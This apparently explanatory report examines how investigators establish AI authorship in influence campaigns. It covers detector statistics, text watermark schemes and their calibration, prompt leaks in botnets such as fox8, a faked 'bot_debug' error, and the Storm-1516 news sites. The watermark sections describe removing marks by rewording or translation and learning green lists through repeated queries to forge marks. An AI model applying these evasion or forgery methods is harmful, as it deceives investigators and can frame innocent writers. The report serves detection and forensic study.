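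These flags correctly indicate that a model helped word the text, but they are very weak evidence that it also supplied the content. Among the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 97.4% of those Gemini wrote from scratch based on the article and 64.4% of those it only reworked. A Pangram flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (97.4/64.4) for distinguishing the first group from the second. For GPTZero, the ratio is about 2.2.

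Together with the results on humanizers, this means that a detector can flag people who polish their own writing with a model and miss those who disguise machine-written text. Suppose an online community has 200 posts that members wrote and then polished with a model, and 50 machine-written posts that a covert operator humanized. If the older-abstract rates applied, Pangram would flag about 128 of the members' posts and, at a detection rate of 4%, two of the operator's.

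Polishing may already be common in published prose. Pangram flagged 24% of the political science abstracts and 27% of the theology abstracts from 2023–2025, compared with 2% in chemistry. It flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology, so AI use is more likely than false positives to explain most of the increase. Some of the flags could still be false positives, since Karr and colleagues found that scores tend to rise with long words and academic vocabulary.

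Polishing has not always pushed scores in this direction. Schnell describes a follow-up to the 2023 experiment on essays by foreign students, in which Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the human-written essays. The average share flagged by seven detectors fell from 61.3% to 11.6%, so ChatGPT's edits made the essays look more human. Park and colleagues found that professional human editing shifted scores enough to matter in practice on only 7 of 13 detectors.

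Translation, which is common in influence operations that target foreign audiences, raises the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?*, note that existing detectors often label machine translations of human articles as machine-generated. They trained a detector, HERO, to separate eight kinds of text: human-written, machine-generated, paraphrased, humanized, and translated from Chinese, Russian, Spanish or French.

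HERO had a mean average precision of 98 out of 100 on New York Times articles processed by Llama 3, the model whose output it had trained on. A score of 100 means that the detector ranks the texts perfectly for every category. The score fell to between 42 and 77 when four models it had not seen processed the newspaper's articles. Even with Llama 3, it was 64 on articles from other news outlets. An investigator usually doesn't know which model an operator used. If a detector flags an English article from a Russian-speaking network, the result may be good evidence that a model produced the wording, but it doesn't show whether the model invented the story or translated what a person had written.

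## Watermark checks as proof of origin

A watermark check uses a provider's secret key to test a passage for the pattern that the provider's model leaves in its text. A match is evidence that the wording came from that provider's model, not just from some machine. The key holder can calculate a false positive rate without collecting human writing, but the calculation relies on assumptions that often do not hold for real text.

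### The green-list test

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a scheme that is still the easiest to follow. A language model computes its token probabilities from raw scores, and the watermark changes those scores in three steps before each draw:

1. A program feeds the previous token and a secret key into a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
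3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the raw score of every green token.

When several words would do equally well, the constant makes the model more likely to choose a green one. When one word is nearly certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model usually chooses it even if it is red.

To test a passage, the key holder rebuilds the lists from the text and counts the green tokens. This requires neither the model nor the prompt. Someone who writes without the key should land on green tokens about as often as chance predicts, so the test measures the excess:

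z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. The numerator is the excess of G over its expected value, and the denominator is the standard deviation of G.

If a passage has 200 tokens and the green list contains half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5), the number of green tokens expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the passage has 130, z is 30/7.07 = 4.24, and the chance of a false match at that score is about 1 in 90,000. This figure uses a normal approximation. The exact binomial probability is about 1 in 75,000.

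If someone replaces the second half of the passage with their own words, the first 100 tokens still include about 65 green ones, and the new 100 include about 50 by chance. The expected G falls to 115 and z to 2.12, a score that about 1 in 60 unmarked passages would reach. Scattered edits lower the score more, because each new token also changes the lists for the token after it. If someone replaces a random half of the tokens, only a quarter of the positions keep both the original token and the one before it. The expected G is then 107.5 and z is 1.06, which about 1 in 7 unmarked passages would reach.

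The mark in this example is fairly weak. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, with δ = 2 and 200-token continuations of news text, the watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens. They flagged passages with z above 4, a threshold with a calculated false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, and caught 98.4% of the watermarked passages. The misses were mainly passages in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing memorised text.

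### How SynthID-Text works

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses the key in the draw itself. *MirrorMark* (2026) sets out the procedure, tournament sampling:

1. The model draws 2ᴸ candidates from its ordinary probabilities, where L is the number of rounds. The same word can come up more than once.
2. The key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking value between 0 and 1 for each word, with new values in each round.
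3. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher value goes through. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". With two rounds, the model might draw "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy" as candidates for the next word. In the first round, "overcast" might beat one "grey" while the other "grey" beats "windy". In the second round, with new values, "grey" might win. If one word were almost certain to come next, all four draws would be the same and the key could not affect the choice. Marks are therefore faint in code and short factual answers. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran Google's open-source version on two open-weight models and found that detection on code was near chance.

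Google also tested the mark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. Users gave marked and unmarked answers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at similar rates. This is good evidence that the mark doesn't make the text worse, but it doesn't show how often the detector reports a mark in unmarked text.

To detect the watermark, the key holder recalculates the values of the words in the passage. These average about 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text, and the average can be used in a z-test like the one for green lists. Google's published work focuses on a different detector, a small model that learns from marked and unmarked examples and outputs a probability. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, avoids this trained detector because the detector's results depend on the training texts. The paper favours the z-test for legal use because a false positive there can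 amount to a wrongful accusation.

### When the calculated error rate holds

A classifier's false positive rate depends on whose writing it is applied to. In a watermark test, the randomness comes from the key. If the provider chose the key at random and the writer doesn't know it, chance determines whether a word is green, for second-language writers and native speakers alike. An expert can then calculate the false positive rate without choosing a population of human writers.

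The calculation also assumes that the coin flips are independent, and repetition breaks this assumption. Suppose a post is a five-token slogan repeated 20 times. There is a 19% chance that at least four of the five tokens are green. If they are, a naive count finds at least 80 green tokens in 100, for a z of 6 or more, which would be a one-in-a-billion event if the flips were independent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated word pair only once. An investigator who pools a network's posts should apply that rule to the whole collection, because posts on the same talking points share phrases.

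Even when repeats are counted only once, the calculated false-positive rate is an average over all the keys a provider might have chosen, while the provider uses one key for a very large number of texts. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average rate is 1%, but a provider that happened to choose one of the worse keys would flag 10% of human texts. Keys differ in this way because human texts share common phrases, so a key that happens to make many common word pairs green raises the green count for almost every writer.

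Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys for each scheme on 12 collections of unmarked text, most with 10,000 passages. They set each test to a false positive rate of 1% and counted a key as failing if its real rate was above 1.5%. For the green-list scheme, 14.7% of keys failed on the worst collection. For textGrain, OpenAI's scheme, 4.5% failed, although the team had to rebuild its detector from a technical report.

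The trained SynthID detector did much worse. No formula gives its error rate, so Dao and colleagues set its threshold using general web text. The detector worked as intended on other text from the same source, but on Python code it flagged over a third of unmarked passages with the average key. Nearly every key passed on about half of the collections, and nearly every key failed on the others. The researchers suspect that the deployed systems use this kind of detector but could not confirm it. If they are right, a match from Google or Anthropic has the same weakness as a classifier's flag, because the error rate depends on how closely the disputed text resembles the calibration text.

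Where a formula exists for the chance of a false match, a stricter threshold solves most of the problem. For a target rate of α, Dao and colleagues recommend flagging a passage only if its calculated chance of a false match is at most α²/4, or 1 in 40,000 for a target of 1%. No key failed at this threshold on any collection. Detection of 1,000-token green-list passages fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%, but it fell more for short passages.

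Even if the 1 in 90,000 from the worked example is the correct average over keys, the mathematics behind this threshold guarantees only that at most one key in 300 has a false positive rate above 1 in 300. Most keys probably have far lower rates, but an expert who tells a court "1 in 90,000" is quoting an average that includes keys the provider never used. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the green-list z-test flagged more unmarked text than its formula predicts.

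Pooling posts increases the risk that a biased key will produce a false positive. Suppose human posts about some war are 51% green under the provider's key, rather than the expected 50%. This bias adds 0.28 to z in a 200-token passage, but it adds 4 in a pool of 1,000 posts with 40,000 tokens, so a pool written entirely by humans would have about an even chance of crossing the threshold. To check for this, the investigator can ask the key holder to test an equally large pool of similar posts by people outside the network.

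### Which providers mark their text

| Provider | Scheme | Text with a mark | Who can run the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool for text as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide, by default | Eligible regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and some others |
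| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; elsewhere only for API customers who opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes OpenAI's scheme as a cross between the green list and an earlier method in which the key supplies the random numbers used to pick each word. A budget limits how much of the randomness in the model's word choice the mark may use up. Meta and Microsoft have also signed the EU's code of practice on marking, but signing it doesn't show that a particular model's text carries a mark.

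Whether text carries a watermark can depend on how a person uses the model. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found no sign of Google's SynthID-Text watermark in the API (programming interface) for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This matched Google's account, which said the watermark was in Gemini's website and app. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry the company's watermark if the user changes the sampling settings.

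Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI began rolling out its text watermark in October 2026 and left it off by default outside the EU. An influence operator in St Petersburg or Tehran who uses ChatGPT would therefore normally get unmarked text, so a negative result from OpenAI's detector would be almost no evidence against ChatGPT's use in such a campaign. Text from before August 2026 is also unlikely to carry a mark unless it came from Gemini.

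### What EU and California law require

Providers have started marking text mainly because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that a later law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the EU market four more months, until 2 December. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* notes that the duty is not retroactive, so providers don't have to mark what their models wrote before August.

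A voluntary code of practice with about 190 signatories gives providers a way to meet the duty. It accepts watermarking as one technique and commits signatories to providing detection. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. One of them, Kalina Bontcheva, explained that marking harms quality only in very short texts. Many posts in influence operations fall below the 200-token threshold.

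California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after legislators delayed it from 1 January. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, suggests that Anthropic's marks may help it comply with that law too. But the Act as California passed it in 2024 covers images, video and audio, not text, so it offers little to investigators of written propaganda.

### Short posts, rewording and translation

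The strength of a match grows with the square root of the text's length. A 40-token post that is 65% green has a z of only 1.9, and about one in 35 unmarked posts would score that high. Ten such posts together have a z of 6. An investigator can therefore pool short posts, provided that the same key marked all of them and the analysis accounts for repetition and bias. If a network mixes marked posts with human-written ones, a match across the pool shows only that some of the text carries the mark.

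Rijo's figures from OpenAI make it possible to work out the strength of a textGrain result. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, but in only 17% after changes to a quarter of the words. If the real false positive rate equals the 1% target, the likelihood ratios are as follows:

| Marked text | Share detected | Ratio for a match | Ratio for no match |
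|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 80% | 80 | 0.20 |
| 400 tokens | 95% | 95 | 0.05 |
| A quarter of the words changed | 17% | 17 | 0.84 |

These ratios compare marked OpenAI text with unmarked text. The last column doesn't help rule out another company's model, or OpenAI text that never had a mark. OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics, where word choice is less free.

A long, strongly marked text can survive much more editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token passage in which every token was green. Even if an attacker who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way, z would still be about 6.3. But providers that want natural prose use weaker marks, and operators can reword everything with a second model at almost no cost. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a removal tool on GitHub had more than 10,000 endorsements, although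 Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked.

Translation can remove a watermark or add one. If an operator generates a post with Claude and translates it with other software, the new words no longer follow Claude's key. If a person writes an article in Russian and Claude translates it, the English version is marked because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the everyday example of a press officer whose own press release picks up a mark when Claude cleans up or translates it. As with a detector's flag on polished text, the match would not show who thought of the content.

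### Open-weight models

The watermarks on Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT text come from software that controls how the model picks its words. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that software, so a campaign using private hardware can produce text with no watermark. Investigators believe the Storm-1516 sites, discussed in a later section, used private hardware.

Building a watermark into a model's weights makes it hard for a user to switch off. GaussMark, one of the schemes that Dao and colleagues tested, adds random noise to part of the network and uses the noise as the key. At the stricter threshold, detection of GaussMark text fell from 99.4% to 89.4%, a larger loss than for the other text schemes. Marking the weights also doesn't help identify text from unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

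Companies that host open models for customers could add their own watermarks. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 100 companies serve the same model, each with its own key and detector. An investigator would have to check a text with all 100 detectors. If each check had an independent false positive rate of 1%, a human text would have a 63% chance of matching at least one key. At a rate of 1 in 90,000, the chance would be about 0.1%. Anyone who reports a match should therefore report how many keys they tried.

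### Forged and misplaced marks

A watermark is useful as proof only if nobody else can produce it. In a green-list scheme that looks back one token, an attacker can send a model thousands of prompts and record which words follow "the" more often than they do in unmarked text. This gradually reveals part of the green list. The attacker can then favour those words to forge a mark or avoid them to remove one, and researchers have demonstrated both on published schemes. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* reports a test that reliably detected SynthID-Text in the open model Gemma-7B from the model's answers alone, although detecting a mark is much easier than forging one.

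Providers can make the key harder to learn by basing each choice on several preceding tokens. SynthID-Text and textGrain both use four. But every edit then disturbs more positions, which makes the mark easier to remove.

A forger may not need to learn anything about the watermark key. Someone who wanted to discredit a journalist for using AI could ask Claude to rewrite one of the journalist's articles, publish the result under the journalist's name and point to the genuine watermark. To frame a provider, a forger could change a few words in a real answer from its model so that a refusal to endorse violence reads as an endorsement. The watermark would probably remain, because providers design it to survive light editing.

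The journalist could answer with dated drafts and the original article. The provider could search its records for the real output, if it kept them. Without such evidence, a watermark match can't prove where the text came from. Anthropic writes that a watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

### Who can run the check and what a court would need

An outside investigator can't run any of these checks without the provider's cooperation. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, is "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. OpenAI justifies its restrictions by citing the risk of missed marks and false positives. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, it calls text watermarks "early technologies with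 significant limitations". Unlimited access to the detector would also be a security risk, because a forger or evader could keep editing a text until the detector gave the desired answer.

Restricted access means that the opposing side in a dispute may be unable to repeat the test. The law firm ArentFox Schiff expects watermarks to appear in disputes about authorship, and notes in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that the weight a court should give them is an open question. Under the *Daubert* factors, a bare "watermark found" would have the same problems as a screenshot of a detector score. At a minimum, the key holder would need to provide:

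- the exact text tested, the score and the threshold, with evidence that nobody chose the threshold after seeing the result;
- the method for calculating the false positive rate, including how it treats repeated phrases;
- the measured rate for the actual key on unmarked text of the same kind and language;
- the models, regions and settings that produced marked text on the relevant date;
- a record of who had access to the key, and of any known leak.

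Little is public about how accurate watermark detectors are or how providers run them. OpenAI has published some detection rates, but The Next Web (2026) found in August that Anthropic had published neither false positive nor false negative rates. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify how any deployed detector is calibrated or how the provider manages its keys.

A court could test the detector without making the key public. An independent expert would mix the disputed text with several hundred comparable texts of known origin, some watermarked and some not, and the provider would score them all without knowing which was which. If none of 300 unwatermarked texts produced a false match, the 3/n rule would support a false positive rate below 1%. Supporting a rate of 1 in 90,000 this way would take about 270,000 unwatermarked texts, so a claim that strong has to rely on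 the mathematics and on the provider's handling of the key.

The court would also need to know whether the provider uses one key for all its customers or a separate key for each, because a match to a separate key would point to that customer's account. Anthropic states that its mark can't identify a person or organisation, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether a mark is present. Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test can tell the two arrangements apart, so the court would have to rely on the provider's records or on an auditor with access to them.

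## The fox8 botnet and accounts exposed by their own error messages

A prompt leak is an instruction, refusal or comment from a language model that someone publishes by mistake. Anyone can spot one by reading the text, without a key or software. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University used leaks to find fox8, a network of Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency websites. Researchers still use these accounts to test detectors.

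### How Yang and Menczer found the accounts

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter posts from October 2022 to April 2023 for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT's refusals often contained at the time. They found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. The results included people who were quoting ChatGPT or joking about it. The search missed accounts whose operators filtered the phrase out or whose models refused in other words or languages.

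The researchers then checked 100 of the accounts by hand. They judged 76 to be people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's answers and the rest to be likely bots, though they warn that these judgements are uncertain because the text reads naturally.

During this check they noticed that some bot-like accounts repeatedly linked to three websites: fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. They kept every account that had linked to at least one of them, which left 1,140. A real person would pass this filter only by repeating the phrase and also sharing an article from an obscure site, so it probably let in few people. But if 24% of the 9,112 accounts were bots, or about 2,200, the filter missed roughly half of them.

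The method also missed any fox8 account that never leaked. The number of repeat leaks gives a rough estimate of how many it missed. Yang and Menczer found 1,205 leaks in the identified accounts' recent tweets, barely more than one per account. If all accounts in the network leaked at random and at the same rate, so few repeats would mean that only about 11% had leaked at all, and that the network had more than 10,000 accounts. This estimate is fragile, and falls to about 3,100 if the leaks in the collected tweets came from only 1,000 accounts. Either figure would mean that the search missed most of the network.

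The evidence that the accounts formed a single network does not depend on their use of AI. The three sites were registered within two days of each other in February 2023, shared an IP address, and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. The accounts used stolen selfies. The probability that any given account had replied to any other was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the other 7,972 accounts that had used the phrase. None of this identifies the operator, whose name the domain registrations concealed.

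The evidence that a model wrote the tweets is much weaker. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 149,783 tweets by the bots in the public dataset, so the leaks make up about 0.8% of them. Yang and Menczer acknowledge they can't guarantee that a model wrote the rest.

### How the detectors of 2023 performed

For comparison, Yang and Menczer used 1,140 human accounts from older research datasets, with tweets from years before ChatGPT. They ran two of their three tools only on the bots, so those tests give no false positive rate. Botometer, which scores an account's profile and behaviour as well as its text, rated almost every bot as human. GPTZero gave near-zero probabilities of machine authorship, even for the leaked refusals.

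The third tool was OpenAI's classifier. According to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023), it correctly flagged 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. It was also "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters. Yang and Menczer used an undocumented interface to bypass the minimum length, scored each tweet separately and averaged the scores for each account.

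The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and the humans 48.6. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision with the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 · precision · true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

The threshold had a high false positive rate despite its F1 of 0.84. Human scores varied much more than bot scores, with a standard deviation of 9.7 against 2.6. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the threshold flagged about 97% of the bots and 34% of the humans, which matches the reported F1. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then about 2.9 again. This is a best case, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same accounts.

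The researchers then tried the method on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it labelled 815 of them (41%) as bots. When they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many had just one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60. If 1% of Twitter accounts had been AI-driven, a likelihood ratio of 2.9 would have meant that only about 3% of the accounts labelled as bots were AI-driven. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

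### Newer detectors on the same accounts

Commercial detectors have since become very accurate on English passages of a few hundred words, but single tweets are still hard. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, including Menczer, tested several research detectors on the fox8 data in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026). They also trained new detectors on pairs of messages from Reddit and Telegram. Each pair contained a real message and a model's imitation of the same user replying in the same thread. The training data included no fox8 tweets.

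| Detector | AUROC, single posts | AUROC, whole accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| OSM-Det | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| New classifier, built on the language model mBERT | 0.72 | 0.99 |

On single posts, Binoculars did little better than guessing. Averaging scores across each account's posts improved every detector's results, and the new classifier reached about 0.97 with only 20 posts per account.

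These results probably overstate how well the detectors recognise AI writing. The human tweets are years older than the bots' tweets, and the bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency, so a detector may be picking up differences in period and subject. The ablation tests in *TRACE-Bot* show that a tool can do very well on the fox8 data without detecting any AI writing. The full system, which combines profiles, behaviour and detector scores, classified 98.5% of accounts correctly. It did equally well with profile data alone, such as the bio, creation date and follower count. With only the scores from two AI-text detectors, accuracy fell to 82%.

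Trokhymovych and colleagues used only the text, so their detectors could not use profile information as a shortcut. They still warn that bots exposed by their own error messages were relatively easy to detect, and that language models have improved since 2023.

### A refusal in reply to Alexey Navalny

On 22 September 2023, the account of Alexey Navalny, the imprisoned Russian opposition leader, posted about his treatment in prison. More than a week later, an account called "Nikki" replied, "I cannot fulfill this request as it goes against OpenAI's use case policy". Thomas (2023), in *Hey, fellow humans!*, traced this reply to a network of at least 64 accounts. Thomas wrote for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Many of the accounts posed as ordinary Americans who supported Ukraine and portrayed Navalny and his colleagues as secretly working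 with the Kremlin.

The refusal is direct evidence about one post. Thomas connected the other accounts to it through their posting patterns, vocabulary, topics and hashtags. The evidence of coordination is good. From late September, 56 accounts were active each day from Monday to Thursday, 45 on Fridays and between seven and nine on weekend days. The evidence that all of them used ChatGPT is weaker, because Thomas inferred it from a change in style around 26 September, when the accounts switched from near-identical messages to varied ones full of strange cooking metaphors.

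Thomas did not attribute the campaign to anyone but noted that the posts matched office hours in Moscow. The posting hours are weak evidence of which country the operators worked in, because clocks in Moscow and Kyiv agreed for 33 of the 42 days measured, until Ukraine's summer time ended on 29 October. The fit with Kyiv seemed slightly worse because Thomas put Kyiv an hour behind. The leaked refusal doesn't show the country either, since anyone with a ChatGPT account could have triggered the same one.

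### What a prompt leak can prove

How strong a leaked error message is as evidence depends on how often people would post the same words without a model. Hardly anyone would write a refusal citing OpenAI's policy in reply to a political post, so a genuine leak has a very high likelihood ratio. A judge can also understand it without an expert on error rates. The party relying on it would mainly have to show that the post is authentic, for instance with an archived copy.

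But a leak is only evidence that a machine wrote the text, and investigators usually want to know whether the account is a bot. The 76 people in Yang and Menczer's sample were sharing real ChatGPT answers, and their accounts were not bots. An investigator who treated the phrase as proof of automation would have been wrong about three times in four. Investigators also need to look at context. A refusal is hard to explain as a quotation when it appears under someone else's political post, from an account that never discusses AI.

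Some leaks contain details that investigators can check. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 X accounts that mostly supported Republican candidates in the 2024 US elections. In May 2024, one account introduced itself to a senator as a language model trained by OpenAI. From June, the leaks named Dolphin, an open-weight model with few restrictions. One post ended with a note that it "does not mention Israel, as specified in the instructions". Others referred to saving kittens and earning a $2,000 tip, and the researchers matched these references to a prompt that Dolphin's creator had published on a blog.

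These leaks revealed the model and part of its instructions, but not the operator. Linvill and Warren could only suggest that the campaign might be domestic, based on its choice of targets. Leaked text that names the model's maker can also be wrong, because open models trained on ChatGPT's answers sometimes name OpenAI. The leaks on Russian news sites, covered in the next section, raise the same difficulty.

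### The "bot_debug" post

Someone can also fake a leak. On 18 June 2024, an X account called hisvault.eth posted what looked like an error message in computer code, remembered by one of its labels, "bot_debug". It listed the origin as "RU" and included a notice that the user's ChatGPT credits had expired and an instruction in Russian: "You will argue in support of the Trump administration on Twitter, speak English". As The Daily Dot's *‘FSB forgot to pay its bill’* reports, many readers concluded that a Russian bot had exposed itself. When one of them joked about the FSB, Russia's security service, the account answered as a bot might and later praised Trump.

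Others doubted it the same day. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a note from X's user fact-checking scheme, in which a user argued that real errors from OpenAI's programming interface have a different format. In a rival note, also in the archive, another user replied that the operator might have used another company's tool, with its own error messages. The objection was fair, since a homemade program can print an error in any format. A forger can also copy the correct format, so the format alone could not show whether the error was genuine.

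In October, OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) called the message a fake that someone had apparently written by hand. The code was not valid JSON, the data format it imitated, and it got the model's name wrong. A badly written program could have made both mistakes, so the company's account records are better evidence. According to OpenAI, the person behind the X account had used its models to write earlier posts, probably from the United States. The instructions mostly told the model to be argumentative, on subjects from motorcycles to whether the world is flat, which doesn't fit the pro-Trump instruction in the supposed leak. The case study describes the records without reproducing them, so outsiders can't check them.

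Both sides in June were partly right. A model had written some of the account's posts, but the message that convinced people of this was fake, and so was the Russian connection. A good detector could have correctly flagged the earlier posts and, by doing so, made the false story look more credible.

One screenshot showed the original hoax post with only five reposts and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. Users then published their own versions as jokes, including one with instructions to defend pineapple on pizza. Anyone who ran Yang and Menczer's kind of search for this message would have collected many of these jokes. Leaks posted before a phrase becomes famous are therefore better evidence than later ones, and an investigator should check whether an account's other posts fit the instruction it seems to have leaked.

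### Why leaks can't show how common AI use is

Chatbot refusals posted by accident expose operators who don't check what they publish. A simple keyword filter would have kept most of fox8's refusals off Twitter. In Stuff (2026), Menczer's team still describes fox8 as "only the tip of the iceberg", because better programmers can filter out such posts or use open models without the safeguards that cause refusals.

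Nobody knows what share of AI-driven accounts leak error messages, so counting the accounts that leak does not show how many use AI. A thousand leaking accounts could mean 2,000 AI-driven accounts if half of them leak, or 100,000 if 1% do. A fall in leaks could mean that fewer operators use AI or that more of them use filters.

The leaks give a skewed picture of what operators ask for. Of the 1,205 fox8 leaks, 81% were refusals to write harmful or hateful content, and another 12% came from requests the model could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter. Yang and Menczer warn against concluding that most of the operator's instructions asked for harmful content, since harmless requests seldom produce a refusal.

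Operators can also learn to avoid the errors that expose them. *Green Cicada Network* (August 2024), by the security firm CyberCX, reported at least 5,000 X accounts that the firm linked to China. Its analysts worked partly from malformed outputs and saw that the operators were already correcting their errors, which would make the network harder to detect. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) reported the network's return and used the accounts' coordinated messages and the structure of their posts to infer that a model was involved. People can also coordinate messages and write to a template, so this evidence is easier to dispute than a refusal that names OpenAI.

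## The Storm-1516 news sites and the attempt to name the model

DCWeekly.org looked like a small conservative news outlet in Washington with 17 writers, none of whom appears to have existed. It was an early part of Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian influence operation that has spread invented stories about Ukraine and Western politicians since at least August 2023. Researchers have argued from the articles on the operation's websites that a language model wrote them, and that the model was probably a version of Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models.

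### How researchers dated DCWeekly's switch to AI

Linvill and Warren (2023), working with the BBC, exposed DCWeekly in *Infektion's Evolution* in December 2023. They were tracing a false story that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. A woman posing as a sacked intern told the story in a video, news sites in Africa picked it up, and DCWeekly presented it to Americans as news. False stories were a small part of the site's output, and the rest was ordinary news from other outlets, which made the site look genuine.

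Linvill and Warren ran the site's "About Us" page through GPTZero, which labelled all 17 sentences as AI-written with more than 90% confidence. They called it extremely likely that AI had written the page. The score alone can't support that much confidence, since they gave no false positive rate for pages of this kind and all 17 sentences came from one page. Their case against the site did not depend on the score.

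Before the site was exposed, the Clemson University team had downloaded almost every article it had posted. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found an abrupt change on 20 September. Until then, every story matched one on a small group of other websites, mainly the Gateway Pundit and RT, word for word except for a few substitutions, such as DCWeekly's name in place of the original outlet's. From that day on, searches for passages from the stories found no matches. Many stories still had the same facts, people, quotations and pictures as an article that Fox News or a Russian state outlet had published the same day. One story from 20 September included a notice that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

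This comparison is better evidence of machine rewriting than a detector score, because the researchers could check many of the articles against their sources. People can also reword articles, but the site published about 94 a day on average over the eight months, and human editors would have had no reason to add notices about GPT-3. Other leaked notes described the instructions, such as to take a "cynical tone" towards NATO and the US government. Some included a score for the source article, so the operators apparently also used a model to help choose which stories to copy.

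The evidence that the model was GPT-3 is weaker, because it depends on text a model generated about itself. Only OpenAI's account records could have confirmed that GPT-3 was used.

### What the switch changed

After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period before it adopted AI. Wack and colleagues chose that period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

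The articles also covered a wider range of topics, with a measure of topic diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45. Guns and crime came up more often, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. AI probably made this possible by letting the operators add the slant they wanted to neutral articles from mainstream outlets. Before, they had to find articles that already had that slant.

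To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Reading either kind made people more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. There was no sign that AI made individual articles more persuasive, but it helped the operators publish more articles and vary them more.

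### Two accounts of the later sites

After DCWeekly was exposed, its operators set up many more sites for audiences in the United States, France and Germany. In May 2025 VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, reported on 77 operations that it attributed to Storm-1516. It also linked 293 websites to CopyCop, a network that Storm-1516 used to publish and spread its stories.

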